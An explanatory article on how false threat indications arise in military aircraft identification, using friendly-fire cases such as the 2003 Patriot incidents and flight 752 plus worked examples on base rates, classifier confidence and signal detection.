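# False threat indications in the cockpit and their effect on visual identification

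## How a pilot tells friend from enemy

A threat indication is any signal, from an aircraft's own equipment or from a network it belongs to, that a contact (an object that a sensor has detected) is or may be hostile. Fighter pilots and air defence crews depend on these indications because their missiles reach well beyond visual range. Visual identification, which means naming an aircraft's type or nationality by looking at it, comes late if at all, so a wrong indication usually reaches the pilot before the aircraft is visible.

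In an ordinary intercept, a fighter patrolling near a border might pick up a radar contact 60 kilometres ahead. The pilot knows only its position, height and speed. The fighter's IFF (identification friend or foe) set sends a radio signal that calls for a coded reply, but none comes. A controller watching the same airspace marks the contact as suspect. Some seconds later, a tone in the pilot's headset signals that the radar warning receiver, which detects radar signals reaching the aircraft, has matched one to a type of radar that enemy fighters carry. The pilot sees the contact only after this, first as a speck and then as an aircraft with visible wings and tail, and has to fire, turn away or keep looking.

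In a typical head-on approach, with distances rounded, two jets each flying at 250 metres a second close a gap of 60 kilometres in two minutes. If the pilot can make out the other aircraft's type only over the last five kilometres, that leaves ten seconds to identify it by eye, after up to 110 seconds of electronic evidence. A pilot who wants a longer look can turn in behind the other aircraft, but this gives a real enemy more time to shoot.

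In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*, a former US Air Force fighter pilot describes the same order of steps, in which a pilot first interrogates the other aircraft from beyond visual range and moves to visual identification only if no friendly reply comes back.

### What each source measures

Instruments measure things like radio codes and flight paths, and people infer from these whether an aircraft is a friend or an enemy. US doctrine, in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Countering Air and Missile Threats* (2017), divides the methods into positive identification, which relies on evidence about the aircraft itself, and procedural identification, which relies on whether the aircraft is following the rules for that airspace.

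Identification friend or foe (IFF) tests whether an aircraft holds the right code. *Modes Of Operation*, a training text for technicians, explains that a transponder in the other aircraft decodes the challenge and, if the coding is correct, automatically sends a prearranged reply on a different frequency. The older military system, Mode 4, changed its code once a day. According to Asia Times, its successor, Mode 5, does so every few seconds, which leaves an enemy very little time to exploit a captured code. Mode 5 also has a special challenge for the moment before weapons release, which a transponder answers even in standby. A valid reply is strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but IFF provides no equivalent evidence that one is an enemy.

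A radar warning receiver measures the frequency, pulse pattern and rough direction of incoming radar signals, then finds the nearest match in a stored library. It can identify the kind of radar illuminating the aircraft, but not who owns it, because opposing sides sometimes fly the same equipment, or whether the operator means to shoot. It also can't detect anything that doesn't transmit. The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026) notes that the receiver in an F-15E, an American strike fighter, would pick up a radar-guided missile, but the aircraft has no sensor to warn of a heat-seeking one, so its crew could fly straight and level until the missile exploded.

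Some radars can estimate an aircraft's type from its echo. Engineers call this non-cooperative target recognition, since the target doesn't have to do anything. Spinning engine blades, for instance, leave a pattern in the returning signal, which software compares with stored examples. This can identify the aircraft's type but not its nationality. In *Iranian F-5 pilots claim credit for Kuwaiti friendly fire shootdowns*, Binnie (2026) reported that three Iranian pilots claimed they had set out to attack a US Army camp in Kuwait in two F-5s. The F-5 is an American design, so even a radar that recognised one perfectly would not show which side it belonged to.

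Shared data links carry tracks between aircraft, ships and ground stations, but they don't measure anything themselves. A track is a system's running record of a contact's position, movement and label. The U.S. Air Force's *Counterair Operations* (2019) describes how crews detect a track, identify and label it, and then pass the result on as fast as possible by data link, voice and text. Friendly aircraft can report their own positions over the same links, and those reports are good evidence. For any other contact, the pilot receives somebody else's conclusion, often without the reasons for it. Sometimes nobody has examined that particular aircraft, because doctrine allows "formation assessment", in which crews extend one aircraft's identity to others flying with it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff describe this as "guilt by association" and warn that it raises the risk of attacking friends and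 of protecting enemies.

Flight plans and safe corridors set routes, heights and times for friendly traffic, and defenders treat an aircraft that keeps to them as friendly. This method can misidentify an enemy that flies down a corridor or a damaged friendly aircraft that strays out of one. International air corridors complicate identification further because civil aircraft, including those an adversary operates, may use them until the proper authority closes the route.

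Controllers on the ground and in radar aircraft such as AWACS, the Airborne Warning and Control System, combine several of these sources and talk to the pilots. With a long-range radar they can sometimes follow an aircraft from takeoff, and the US Office of Technology Assessment remarked in *Who Goes There* (1993) that few people would dispute the identity of a fighter that had just left an enemy airfield. Controllers can rely on this inference only while the radar track is unbroken. The radar may fail to separate the fighter from a friendly aircraft passing close by, or a mountain may hide the fighter. Once a distinct echo returns, the radar cannot show which airfield that aircraft came from.

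The last method is visual identification. The pilot looks at the other aircraft's shape, size and movement and, from close enough, its markings. This requires no code, library or cooperation from the other aircraft. Depending on distance, light and training, the pilot can identify the type and sometimes the nationality, but not the intent. Pilots can also misidentify what they see. In 1994 two US F-15s shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over Iraq, killing 26 people. TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18’s Triple Friendly Fire Shootdown Gets Stranger By The Day* mentions this case.

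### What the labels mean

A display has to reduce all this evidence to one symbol. The Department of Defense's *Joint Military Symbology* (2014), since replaced by a later edition, lists six standard identities, plus "pending" for tracks not yet assigned one.

| Label | Colour | Meaning in plain terms |
|---|---|---|
| Pending | Yellow | Nobody has yet tried to identify the track |
| Unknown | Yellow | Somebody has evaluated the track and could not identify it |
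| Friend | Cyan | The track belongs to one's own or allied forces |
| Assumed friend | Cyan | The track is probably a friend, without confirmation |
| Neutral | Green | The track neither supports nor opposes one's own side |
| Suspect | Red | Something about the track's behaviour, origin, nationality or other characteristics makes it potentially hostile |
| Hostile | Red | The track meets the operation's criteria for an enemy |

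The symbols for "suspect" and "hostile" aircraft are both red, so the pilot has to use the outline to tell an aircraft that might be an enemy from one that is. That seems difficult in a glance of a second or two. The standard uses the word "zombie" for a suspect aircraft that is obeying air traffic rules or following a recognised traffic pattern, so a contact can behave exactly like an airliner and still show up red. Radio language is more cautious. *Multiservice Codes Applicable to Flight Test* defines "bogey" as a radar or visual contact of unknown identity.

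The label "hostile" has no single fixed meaning. The Joint Chiefs of Staff let the commander of the operation set the criteria for each label, and the commander can change them between phases of the fighting. Two allied forces could therefore put the same word on a screen and mean different things by it, unless they have compared their criteria beforehand.

An aircraft that doesn't answer a military IFF challenge is unknown, because the silence could come from an enemy, an airliner that carries no military codes, or a friend whose transponder is off, broken or loaded with the wrong codes. Silence may justify some added suspicion, but how much depends on how often friends fail to answer and on who else is flying nearby. The Aviationist says that a missing reply alone is not sufficient reason to open fire, and that standard Western procedure calls for a visual check when other means can't establish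 identity. The former pilot in Air & Space Forces Magazine said that even a switched-off transponder is "not a basis to engage".

Under procedural identification, a defender may assume that an aircraft is hostile if it breaks the airspace rules and no positive method has identified it. A defender acting on a commander's authority can therefore properly treat a silent aircraft in the wrong place as hostile. A different rule now applies to the aircraft, but its silence is no better evidence of allegiance than before.

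### From detection to firing

Four judgements come between the first radar echo and a missile launch. Detection establishes that something is there. Classification sorts it by kind, such as a drone or an airliner, or more specifically as an F-15E. Identification assigns it to a side. Then somebody decides whether to fire. (Usage varies, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff use "classification" for the label that identification produces.) A system can detect and classify an aircraft correctly but still misidentify it, as the F-5 example shows.

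Doctrine sets separate authorities for identifying an aircraft, preparing to attack it and shooting at it. Identification authority is the power to assign a label. Commit authority lets a commander prepare an attack, for example by sending a fighter to intercept, but shooting requires engagement authority. Even where one unit holds both commit and engagement authority, the decision to engage remains a separate one.

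How accurate an identification must be depends on the decision it supports. U.S. Air Force doctrine defines combat identification as characterising a detected object accurately enough to support an engagement decision. The 2023 edition barely changed this definition; the *Summary of Key Changes for AFDP 3-01, Counterair Operations* notes that "achieving" replaced "attaining". A label that is accurate enough to justify sending a fighter to look may not be nearly accurate enough to justify firing a missile, yet the symbol looks the same in both cases.

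Automation can combine these steps. Patriot missile batteries and ships with the Aegis air defence system can assign identities without human involvement. This reduces the workload and saves time when the sky is crowded, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff warn that it can also lead to friendly fire, attacks on civilians, and accidentally protecting the enemy. The U.S. Air Force also calls for "great caution" with autonomous combat identification.

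### When the label and the eye disagree

A false positive, or false alarm, is a threat indication for a contact that is not a threat, such as a warning about the silent, unidentified aircraft in the intercept if it turns out to be an airliner. A miss is a real threat for which the system gives no indication, such as a heat-seeking missile that reaches an aircraft whose receiver gave no warning.

The pilot can add their own errors to those of the system. Anchoring means giving an early piece of information more influence over the final judgement than it merits. An anchored pilot looks at the approaching aircraft but interprets an ambiguous shape as the fighter that the controller mentioned a minute ago. Automation bias means relying on an automated cue instead of checking other available information. A pilot with this bias sees the red symbol and hardly looks at the aircraft. Anchoring can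 start from a human voice as easily as from a machine, and it can occur together with automation bias.

The loss of three American F-15Es over Kuwait on 2 March 2026, the third day of the US war with Iran, may be a case of this kind, though the evidence is thin. All six crew members survived. US Central Command said that Kuwaiti air defences had shot the aircraft down by mistake, and press reports then attributed the shootdown to a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 fighter that fired three missiles. Antena 3's *Un pilot kuweitian e cel care a doborât, de unul singur* (2026), relaying the Wall Street Journal's sources at third hand, adds that Kuwaiti forces were on high alert and declared the F-15Es hostile when they appeared on radar. If that is right, the aircraft were labelled hostile before any visual identification.

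The Aviationist's *Unverified Video Showing Kuwaiti F/A-18 Engaging U.S. F-15E Raises New Questions* (2026) describes unverified footage in which the Kuwaiti pilot seems to engage at least one F-15E within visual range, probably close enough to recognise it. TWZ considers whether he mistook the F-15Es for Iranian MiG-29s, finds it highly improbable that anyone would make that mistake three times at close range, and doesn't rule out a deliberate attack. If the aircraft had been firmly labelled hostile early on, a repeated mistake would be somewhat less strange, because the three judgements would not have been independent. But these accounts don't establish what the pilot saw or what controllers had told him, so the case is weak evidence.

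Being close to an object does not always help a pilot identify it, either. On 4 December 2026, a US F-16 went down over the Strait of Hormuz. DeCamp (2026), in *US F-16 That Crashed Near Iran Likely Taken Down by Friendly Fire*, relayed a New York Times report that the leading theory was a shot from a second F-16. IBTimes UK's *Intercepts Show Iranians Confused Over Who Downed US F-16* (2026) reported that the cause had not been established. In that article, an unnamed US official said that escorting ships there means flying close to drones and missiles, "so it's hard to tell what's what". The official also said near-incidents of friendly fire were common.

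When the label reads "hostile" and the pilot sees what looks like a friend, or the reverse, which one to trust depends partly on how often each is wrong. It also depends on whether the pilot's judgment is independent of the label, since a pilot who already expects an enemy may see one. Doctrine treats always waiting for visual identification as too risky in some situations. Under a mass attack, for example, commanders may accept less certain identification, and more risk to friends, so that fewer attackers get through. But if pilots always follow the label, each false positive could lead to a shootdown.

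## How a false threat indication arises

A system produces a threat indication by measuring a signal, working out which contact it came from, comparing it with stored descriptions and applying rules to choose a label. A false indication can start at any of these steps, often while the sensor is working correctly. Four errors recur in the public record. A system or its user may take a missing friendly reply as a sign of hostility, attribute a real signal to the wrong side, put a correct measurement in the wrong place, or label an unfamiliar object as a familiar one. One shootdown can involve several of these errors.

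### A missing friendly reply

An IFF set sends a challenge and listens briefly for a reply. If a valid reply comes back from the right direction and distance, the computer marks the track as a friend. Without one, the system can't distinguish an enemy from a friend whose transponder is faulty or wrongly coded. Two working sets can also fail to connect if the airframe blocks the antenna during a turn or the sets use different frequencies.

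How the computer then classifies the contact depends on its rules. According to Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile*, the Patriot, the US Army's main ground-based air defence missile system, judges a contact by its speed and height as well as its transponder signal, and shows it as hostile if it fits the profile of an enemy aircraft or missile. Even if a missing transponder signal isn't enough by itself to make the system show an aircraft as hostile, it removes the evidence that would most clearly have marked the aircraft as a friend, and a friend flying fast towards the battery may then fit the rest of the profile.

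The operator sees the result as a symbol. Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing* describes Patriot screens on which symbols for friend, foe or unknown move across a digital map. The symbol alone doesn't distinguish a friend with a broken transponder from an enemy that has no valid code. Repeating the challenge may not help either, because a failed transponder will keep giving no reply, and each further failure to reply adds almost no information. Repetition helps mainly when the cause is brief, such as a blocked antenna.

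The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Department of Defense, reviewed the Patriot's performance in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. It found that Mode 4, the encrypted IFF system then in use, "performed very poorly", and that many training exercises had already revealed the problem. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in an area with some 60 Patriot fire units, so the Board estimated that the units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. With two million observations, for example, a fault that occurred once in 100,000 would leave a friendly aircraft without a valid reply 20 times. The public summary gives no failure rate, and the full report is classified.

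A fault common to the whole IFF system could recur without coincidence. The Board's finding therefore weakens an objection published in the Los Angeles Times in 2003, that something as simple as a broken transponder was unlikely to explain three separate friendly-fire incidents involving Patriots. The UK defence ministry linked one of the three, the loss of a British Tornado, to a failure of the aircraft's IFF (The Register, 2004).

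The US military intends IFF to be one part of an identification process that also uses other methods, according to *Mark XIIA Identification Friend or Foe (IFF) Mode 5*, from the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E). A Patriot battery in Iraq often had few other methods available. The Defense Science Board found that the communication links between Patriots, AWACS aircraft and Aegis ships were inadequate, so a battery could be "very much alone".

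### A real signal assigned to the wrong side

On 24 March 2003, the ground radar of an American Patriot missile battery locked on to a US Air Force F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf in Iraq, tracking it closely enough to guide a missile. The pilot fired a HARM, a missile that homes in on radar transmissions, and damaged the radar. Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery* reported no US casualties, and an unnamed defence official quoted in Dawn's *F-16 attacks Patriot radar* (2003) said the radar stood some distance from the rest of the battery.

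The F-16's warning equipment had received a genuine signal from a radar that was tracking the aircraft, but the radar's owner was misidentified. The Defense Science Board, which was briefed on the Air Force's investigation, wrote that the F-16 fired on a battery "believed to be an enemy surface-to-air missile system".

It is harder to establish what the cockpit displayed, because none of the accounts cited here gives the symbol or radar name that the pilot saw. According to a 2004 article reproduced in the AI Incident Database, the pilot received an alert that a radar had targeted him and assumed it was an enemy's. Philip Coyle, a former head of weapons testing at the Pentagon, was guessing when he told the Los Angeles Times that the pilot probably knew a missile radar was tracking him but may not have known it was a Patriot.

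The radar type shown on the pilot's display, if any, would indicate where the error began. Iraq had no Patriots, so a display that correctly identified one would have been enough to show that the radar was friendly. If the display showed an Iraqi radar, the receiver had matched the signal to the wrong entry in its library. If it showed only that some missile radar had locked on, the pilot himself assumed the radar was Iraqi.

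There is some indirect evidence that crews could recognise a Patriot. Trench Art quotes Benjamin Lambeth's history of the air war, *The Unseen War*, in which crews who found a Patriot locked on to them manoeuvred hard and asked AWACS to have the battery break its lock. They could hardly have made that request without at least suspecting that a Patriot was tracking them. But the Air Force insisted that the pilot in this strike did not know what was tracking him. Another F-16 pilot was unapologetic about the strike, saying that Patriots had been locking on to them regularly and that one fewer radar could now do so. His remark shows how pilots felt about Patriots, but it is poor evidence of what was on this pilot's display. The Air Force's version seems more likely, though the service had an obvious interest in it.

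The accounts also disagree about what the Patriot crew and the F-16 were doing. *Patriots Aim at Friendly Forces* (2003) cites a Washington Post report that the battery apparently locked on and prepared to fire. In StrategyPage's unsigned *Air Defense* (2003), the crew had taken cover from Iraqi mortar fire and left the radar and launcher on automatic. StrategyPage also reports that the F-16 was searching for Iraqi air defences, whereas Dewitte (2003) writes in *U.S. F-16 fires on Patriot missile battery in friendly fire incident* that it was on its way to a mission near Baghdad. A pilot searching for Iraqi air defences would have had more reason to expect an Iraqi radar.

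Years earlier, the same inference had been acceptable grounds for firing. In November 1996, two F-16 pilots patrolling the no-fly zone over southern Iraq fired anti-radiation missiles in separate incidents after their warning gear indicated that Iraqi radar was tracking them. Pentagon officials said both had acted appropriately (Kozaryn, 1996, *Warning Gear Triggers Missile Strikes*). A pilot on those patrols could reasonably expect a missile radar on the ground to be Iraqi. By late March 2003, however, American and allied forces had up to 62 Patriot fire units in the theatre, some of them moving into Iraq behind the advancing troops, so a lock-on warning was weaker evidence of an enemy even if the receiver worked as before.

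Friendly signals can also create a contact where there is no object. In the first week of the 1991 Gulf War, Patriot batteries fired at missiles that did not exist. The US Department of Defense later reviewed the firings and traced them to stray signals from American equipment, including AWACS aircraft, jamming pods on fighters and communications systems. The design of the Patriot's radar left its back open to these signals, and software flaws led the computer to process them as targets. The operators saw an incoming missile, but the batteries were running automatically at that stage and the soldiers had no part in the decision to fire.

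The review counted 20 false targets, the first on 18 January, and found no sign that Patriots engaged any after 23 January. Reports differ on whether the batteries fired 22 or 24 missiles at them. The first real ballistic missile attack on that theatre came only on the evening of 20 January.

For two days, then, every Patriot engagement there was against a missile that did not exist, yet people nearby found what seemed to be evidence of an attack. After the launches on 18 January, one battery received credit for a first successful interception of a Scud, the ballistic missile that Iraq was using. Another unit reported three powerful explosions over Dhahran Air Base in Saudi Arabia, and a reconnaissance vehicle searched for chemical agents and found none. One chronology attributed the explosions to a friendly aircraft releasing its bombs, but troops who heard explosions after a missile warning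 had little reason to doubt the warning. The review found only one record from the time that correctly described the reports of an attack as erroneous.

The Army changed the software and fitted makeshift shrouds to the backs of the radars, which stopped the false targets. It also switched the batteries to manual engagement, which could not remove a false target from the screen but gave an operator the chance to reject it.

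The same review logged at least 60 other false alarms about Scuds and attributed most to misread infrared detections by satellites. Bombs, flares and demolitions produce sudden heat, and warnings had to go out quickly to give people time to take shelter. On 17 January, the 250 members of an Army field hospital spent two hours in masks and chemical suits, and later learned that the supposed Scuds on radar were returning American B-52 bombers.

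### A correct measurement in the wrong place

A radar measures a contact's direction relative to its own antenna. To place the contact on a map, the computer has to add the direction the radar vehicle is facing. If that figure is wrong, the whole picture rotates around the radar, so every contact appears at the correct distance but on the wrong bearing.

For a contact at distance *r* and an alignment error *δ*, the displayed position is 2*r* sin(*δ*/2) away from the true one. At 10 kilometres, an error of one degree shifts the displayed position by about 175 metres, and an error of 105 degrees shifts it by almost 16 kilometres.

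Iranian investigators put the error at 105 degrees in the shootdown of Ukraine International Airlines flight 752. Iran's air defences were on high alert for a counterattack on 8 January 2020, a few hours after the country had fired ballistic missiles at US positions in Iraq. The Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps shot down the Boeing 737 with a mobile Tor-M1 launcher shortly after takeoff from Tehran, killing all 176 people on board.

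Under the international rules for air accidents, Iran led the investigation into its shootdown of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752, as the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Air transportation safety investigation A20F0002* explains. The official final report therefore came from Iran's Aircraft Accident Investigation Board. The Government of Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021) examines that report's claims with the help of missile experts and classified intelligence.

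According to the final report, the crew introduced the alignment error when they moved the launcher 100 metres at 04:54. An earlier Iranian report put the error at 107 degrees, according to South China Morning Post's *Iran blames misaligned radar shooting down Ukrainian jet*. The crew switched the launcher from standby to operation at 06:07, and flight 752 departed at 06:12. It was coming from the airport, southeast of the launcher, but on the operator's screen it seemed to approach from the southwest, the direction of Iraq. The crew tried to notify the coordination centre within 30 seconds of detecting the aircraft, but recorded data indicate that the message never arrived, according to Janes. The operator judged the contact to be a threat and fired without the required approval. He fired again when the first missile seemed to have failed.

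The alignment error explains the contact's apparent direction but little else. Rotating the picture doesn't change a contact's height or speed, and the Canadian team's experts agreed that the error should not have affected how the operator perceived either. Flight 752 was climbing, while a cruise missile attacking Tehran would probably have been flying level or descending. It is uncertain how clearly the operator could see this, because the team did not know how precisely this launcher displayed height. The main screen on such systems typically shows an unidentified object only as an icon, with rings to mark distance. The team seems to have been undecided about what the equipment could do. It wrote that a Tor in good condition should let its operator tell a cruise missile from a large airliner, but elsewhere that the system can't easily do so by itself.

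The alignment error may also have affected where the operator looked. If he had orders to watch a particular sector, the display would have shown that sector as facing Iraq. The experts thought he might have fixated on contacts there and paid too little attention to signs that this contact was an airliner taking off.

A missing IFF reply may have added to the problem. The airliner's transponder was working, but Russian military IFF sets are known to send challenges in a different frequency band from the one civil transponders use. The Canadian team could not determine whether this launcher carried such a set or whether the crew had switched it on. If the set was in use, it might have received no reply from the airliner, even though the airliner was answering air traffic control normally.

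The Canadian team considered a misalignment likely, but doubted Iran's explanation of it. Such launchers don't typically need realigning after a short move under their own power. The team also found it hard to believe that a crew on high alert had left its launcher on standby for over an hour. If the radar was instead running with the alignment error, any of the nine other flights that had left the same airport that night would also have shown up in the wrong place while within its range, giving the crew and its commanders a chance to notice. Iran has not released the launcher's recorders, which might settle the question.

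Canada had lost 55 citizens and was seeking reparations when it reviewed the Iranian report, so it had strong reason to look for evidence of a deliberate attack. It found none, which makes the basic account of a mistaken identification more credible. However, its team concluded that the misalignment alone should not have led to a launch.

A system can also attach a correct measurement to the wrong track. When two sensors report slightly different positions, the computer must determine whether they have detected one aircraft or two. If it merges a friendly and an enemy aircraft into one track, it can label the friendly one as an enemy. The Defense Science Board found that in 2003 American air defences could not reliably match tracks from different kinds of sensor.

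Theodore Postol, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), suggested that the Patriot shootdowns of that year had a similar cause. In his account, reported in *Preventing "Fratricide"* (MIT Technology Review, 2005), batteries standing close together picked up one another's radar signals and generated false targets, as in 1991. The computers then matched these false targets with real friendly aircraft nearby, and the crews concluded that they were looking at missiles. This remains a hypothesis. The Board's public summary does not mention it, and Raytheon, which builds the Patriot, declined to be interviewed.

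### An object outside the library

A classifier takes measurements of an object and scores how well they fit each type it was built to recognize. A radar warning receiver compares them with the entries in its library, while a trained model has no library and relies on patterns learned from its training images. Both return the best match, even if the object belongs to none of those types.

Many trained models turn their scores into percentages with a formula called softmax. For scores *z*₁, *z*₂ and so on, the share given to type *k* is *e* to the power *z*ₖ divided by the sum of the same expression over all known types. The shares always add up to 100%, so the model cannot assign any share to "none of these".

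Suppose a model sorts aircraft into three types, and a familiar aircraft scores 2, 1 and 0. The formula gives the best match 67%. An unfamiliar aircraft that fits all three types badly might score −3, −5 and −6, and its best match gets 84%. The formula uses only the differences between scores, so a poor match can get a higher percentage than a good one. If the display shows only the name of the best match, the operator has no sign that the match was poor.

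Designers can add a threshold below which the system returns "unknown". With a higher threshold, the system gives fewer wrong names but also rejects more known types seen in poor conditions, including real threats.

The public measurements from 2025 and 2026 cover ground vehicles imaged from above with synthetic aperture radar, which combines echoes gathered along a flight path. *ATRNet-STAR* (2025) introduced a data set of 40 vehicle types in five kinds of terrain. In its tests, methods that had done well on earlier data performed poorly when the terrain or the viewing angle changed.

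In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) began with an older benchmark of ten military vehicles, on which modern networks score about 99%. Shaya blanked out the vehicle in each image and left only a 16-pixel-wide frame of ground around it. A network trained and tested on these frames still named the missing vehicle correctly 73% of the time, against 10% by chance. The ground in the training and test images was so alike that the network could score well without seeing a vehicle.

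Using the newer data, Shaya trained a network on images of vehicles in two simple kinds of terrain. It correctly named 96.8% of vehicles in new images of the same terrain, but 22.8% in three more cluttered kinds. A second network, trained and tested on images with the vehicles' surroundings blanked out, correctly named 30.8% in the cluttered terrain, so the background had caused some of the first network's errors.

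The viewing angle had a large effect too. Shaya varied how steeply the radar looked down and kept the number of training images constant.

| Gap between the test angle and the nearest training angle | Average share of vehicles named correctly |
|---|---|
| 15 degrees | 57% |
| 30 degrees | 39% |
| 45 degrees | 26% |

It was important to have examples close to the angle at which the radar would later view the vehicle. Spreading the same number of images over more angles did not help.

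Another of Shaya's experiments most closely resembles the problem of an incomplete threat library. The network had training images of most vehicle types at the test angle, but for a few types the nearest images were 45 degrees away. It identified those few correctly 9.0% of the time, compared with 22.4% when it had no images of any type at the test angle. Most of its wrong answers were types that the library covered well. Adding examples to a library can therefore make identification worse for the types still missing. If a military library covers enemy equipment more fully than friendly or civilian equipment, the system will probably misidentify unfamiliar friendly equipment as enemy more often than the reverse, though Shaya did not test this.

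Shaya also tried a model already trained on about 180,000 radar images. It relied even more on the background and scored 16.8% in the new terrain. He tried only one way of adapting that model, so a better method might raise the score.

These percentages are not error rates for air defence systems. An aircraft in the sky has much less background to mislead a classifier, so the results on terrain probably apply least here. Any system that learns from examples has trouble with viewing angles and types missing from those examples, but how much accuracy it would lose with aircraft has to be measured separately.

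### Why the label hides the error

All four errors can put the same symbol on the screen, so nobody can tell from the symbol whether a radio reply, a position or a match score was wrong. Detecting each error requires different evidence.

| Error | What could reveal it |
|---|---|
| A friend gave no valid reply | A position report from the aircraft over a data link, or a controller who has followed it since takeoff |
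| The signal came from a friendly source | A current list of the friendly radars and other transmitters nearby |
| The position or track is wrong | Another sensor's position for the same contact, or known traffic showing up in the wrong places |
| The object is not in the library | The raw match score, or a sensor that measures something different |

A check that works against one error may be useless against another. A better threat library would not have corrected the Tor launcher's alignment, and a correct IFF reply from the F-16 would not have shown its pilot who owned the radar below.

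A second operator is only a partial safeguard. Tim Carey, a Raytheon vice president, told the Los Angeles Times that in a busy battle both Patriot operators use the same display and work together to confirm targets. Each can catch the other misreading a symbol, but any earlier system error appears on both displays. Data links can also spread the error to crews on other ships or aircraft, who may mistake the red symbol for independent confirmation of their allies' reports.

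## How often a threat indication is wrong, and what false alarms do to its users

Engineers test a warning system on contacts whose identity they know and count how many it labels correctly. A pilot starts with the label and needs to know how likely the contact is to be hostile. That likelihood depends on the system's accuracy and on the base rate, the share of contacts in a given place and time that are hostile.

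Suppose that 1,000 contacts pass through an area and 20 of them are hostile. A system that flags 95% of hostile contacts and 5% of the others will correctly flag 19 hostile contacts and miss one, but it will also flag 49 of the 980 contacts that are not hostile. Only 19 of its 68 threat indications are correct, which gives a positive predictive value of 28%. A pilot who has heard that the system is "95% accurate", and so feels 95% sure of an indication, overestimates the probability that the contact is hostile more than threefold.

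Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, gives the same answer. It is easiest to use with odds:

odds after the indication = odds before it × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the chance of an indication if the contact is hostile, divided by the chance of one if it isn't. Here it is 0.95 / 0.05, or 19. Before the indication, the odds that a contact is hostile are 20 to 980, or 1 to 49. Afterwards they are 19 to 49, which again means 19 chances in 68. The indication is strong evidence, since it raises the probability from 2% to 28%, but the contact is still probably not hostile.

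The same system gives very different results at other base rates:

| Hostile contacts per 1,000 | Correct indications | False alarms | Chance that a flagged contact is hostile | Chance that an unflagged contact is hostile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 1 | about 50 | 2% | 0.005% |
| 20 | 19 | 49 | 28% | 0.1% |
| 200 | 190 | 40 | 83% | 1.3% |
| 500 | 475 | 25 | 95% | 5% |

If an attack raises the number of hostile contacts from 20 to 200, a pilot should trust the same indication much more. The pilot should also be less reassured by the absence of an indication, because a contact without one is now about 12 times as likely to be hostile.

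However, the base rate can be low even in a war. The Defense Science Board counted nine enemy ballistic missiles and some 41,000 coalition sorties in 30 days of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Patriot batteries engaged all nine missiles and shot down two coalition aircraft. That is one mistaken shootdown for every 20,500 sorties, yet two of the 11 targets, or 18%, were friendly. The per-sortie rate is rough, because some aircraft never came near a battery and others passed several.

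Being on alert can also mislead a crew about the base rate of hostile contacts. When Iran shot down flight 752 in 2020, its forces had good reason to expect an American attack, and therefore more hostile contacts, but airliners were still taking off from Tehran. A crew should also use the base rate for contacts like the one on its screen, and very few aircraft climbing away from a civil airport are hostile. The crew that shot down flight 752 could not tell where it had come from because their launcher was misaligned.

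Designers can build an assumption about the base rate into the equipment. The Pentagon's test office reported in *Suite of Integrated Radio Frequency Countermeasures (SIRFC) (AN/ALQ-211)* that a new radar warning receiver for special operations helicopters gave false alarms because it confused threat signals with harmless ones. The office suggested a separate signal library for each theatre of operations. Leaving a radar out of a theatre's library amounts to assuming that nobody there will use it. This prevents false alarms about that radar, but the crew may get no proper warning if one appears.

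### The trade-off between false alarms and misses

Signal detection theory distinguishes between how well a system can tell threats from harmless contacts and how readily it gives a warning. A system might combine its measurements into a single score. Hostile contacts tend to score higher than harmless ones, but the two groups overlap. The designer chooses a threshold, and the system flags every contact that scores above it.

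The distance between the two groups' average scores, in standard deviations, is the system's sensitivity, written *d*′. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width,

*d*′ = *z*(share of threats flagged) − *z*(share of harmless contacts flagged)

where *z* converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. For 95% the position is 1.645 and for 5% it is −1.645, so the system in the example has a *d*′ of 3.29. Moving the threshold leaves *d*′ unchanged but exchanges one kind of error for the other. With 20 hostile contacts in 1,000, the results are as follows:

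| Threshold | Threats flagged | Harmless contacts flagged | Misses | False alarms | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 83% | 1% | about 3 | about 10 | 63% |
| Middle | 95% | 5% | 1 | 49 | 28% |
| Low | 99% | 17% | 0.2 | about 164 | 11% |

With the low threshold, the system almost never misses an enemy, but about nine in ten of its indications are false. Designers can reduce misses and false alarms at the same time only by raising *d*′, for example with a better sensor or by adding information from an independent one.

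Designers of safety alarms usually choose a low threshold. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* calls this the fail-safe approach, in which designers try to miss as few critical events as possible and accept that most alarms will be false. This seems reasonable for a system that only releases flares, since a false alarm wastes some flares and a miss can lead to the loss of the aircraft. A low threshold is harder to justify when someone may fire a missile because of the indication.

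Earlier warnings also tend to increase false alarms. *Exploring False Warnings and Modalities for Emergency Vehicle Alerts*, a study of drivers, notes that an early alert gives more time to prepare but is more likely to prove false because the danger may disappear. A fighter that seems to be approaching from 60 kilometres away may likewise turn for home.

The US Army faced this trade-off in 2005, when it sent 68 aircraft, mostly helicopters, to a combat zone with a new missile warning system that released flares automatically. According to the test office's *Advanced Threat Infrared Countermeasures/Common Missile Warning System (ATIRCM/CMWS)*, the Army stopped using the system because of its high false alarm rate, then allowed it again after extra training. The Army also adopted software tailored to current operations, which made the system more usable but covered a shorter list of threats,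 and left the full list for a later upgrade. In a later report under the same title, the office wrote that it had found the system effective and suitable for combat in Iraq and Afghanistan.

### When two warnings are one piece of evidence

Suppose a second system, just as accurate as the first, also flags the contact. If the two systems make their errors independently, applying Bayes' rule again raises the odds that the contact is hostile from 19:49 to 361:49, and the probability from 28% to 88%.

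If the second display only repeats the first system's track, it shows the same symbol as the first whether or not the contact is hostile. The repeated symbol therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the probability that the contact is hostile stays at 28%.

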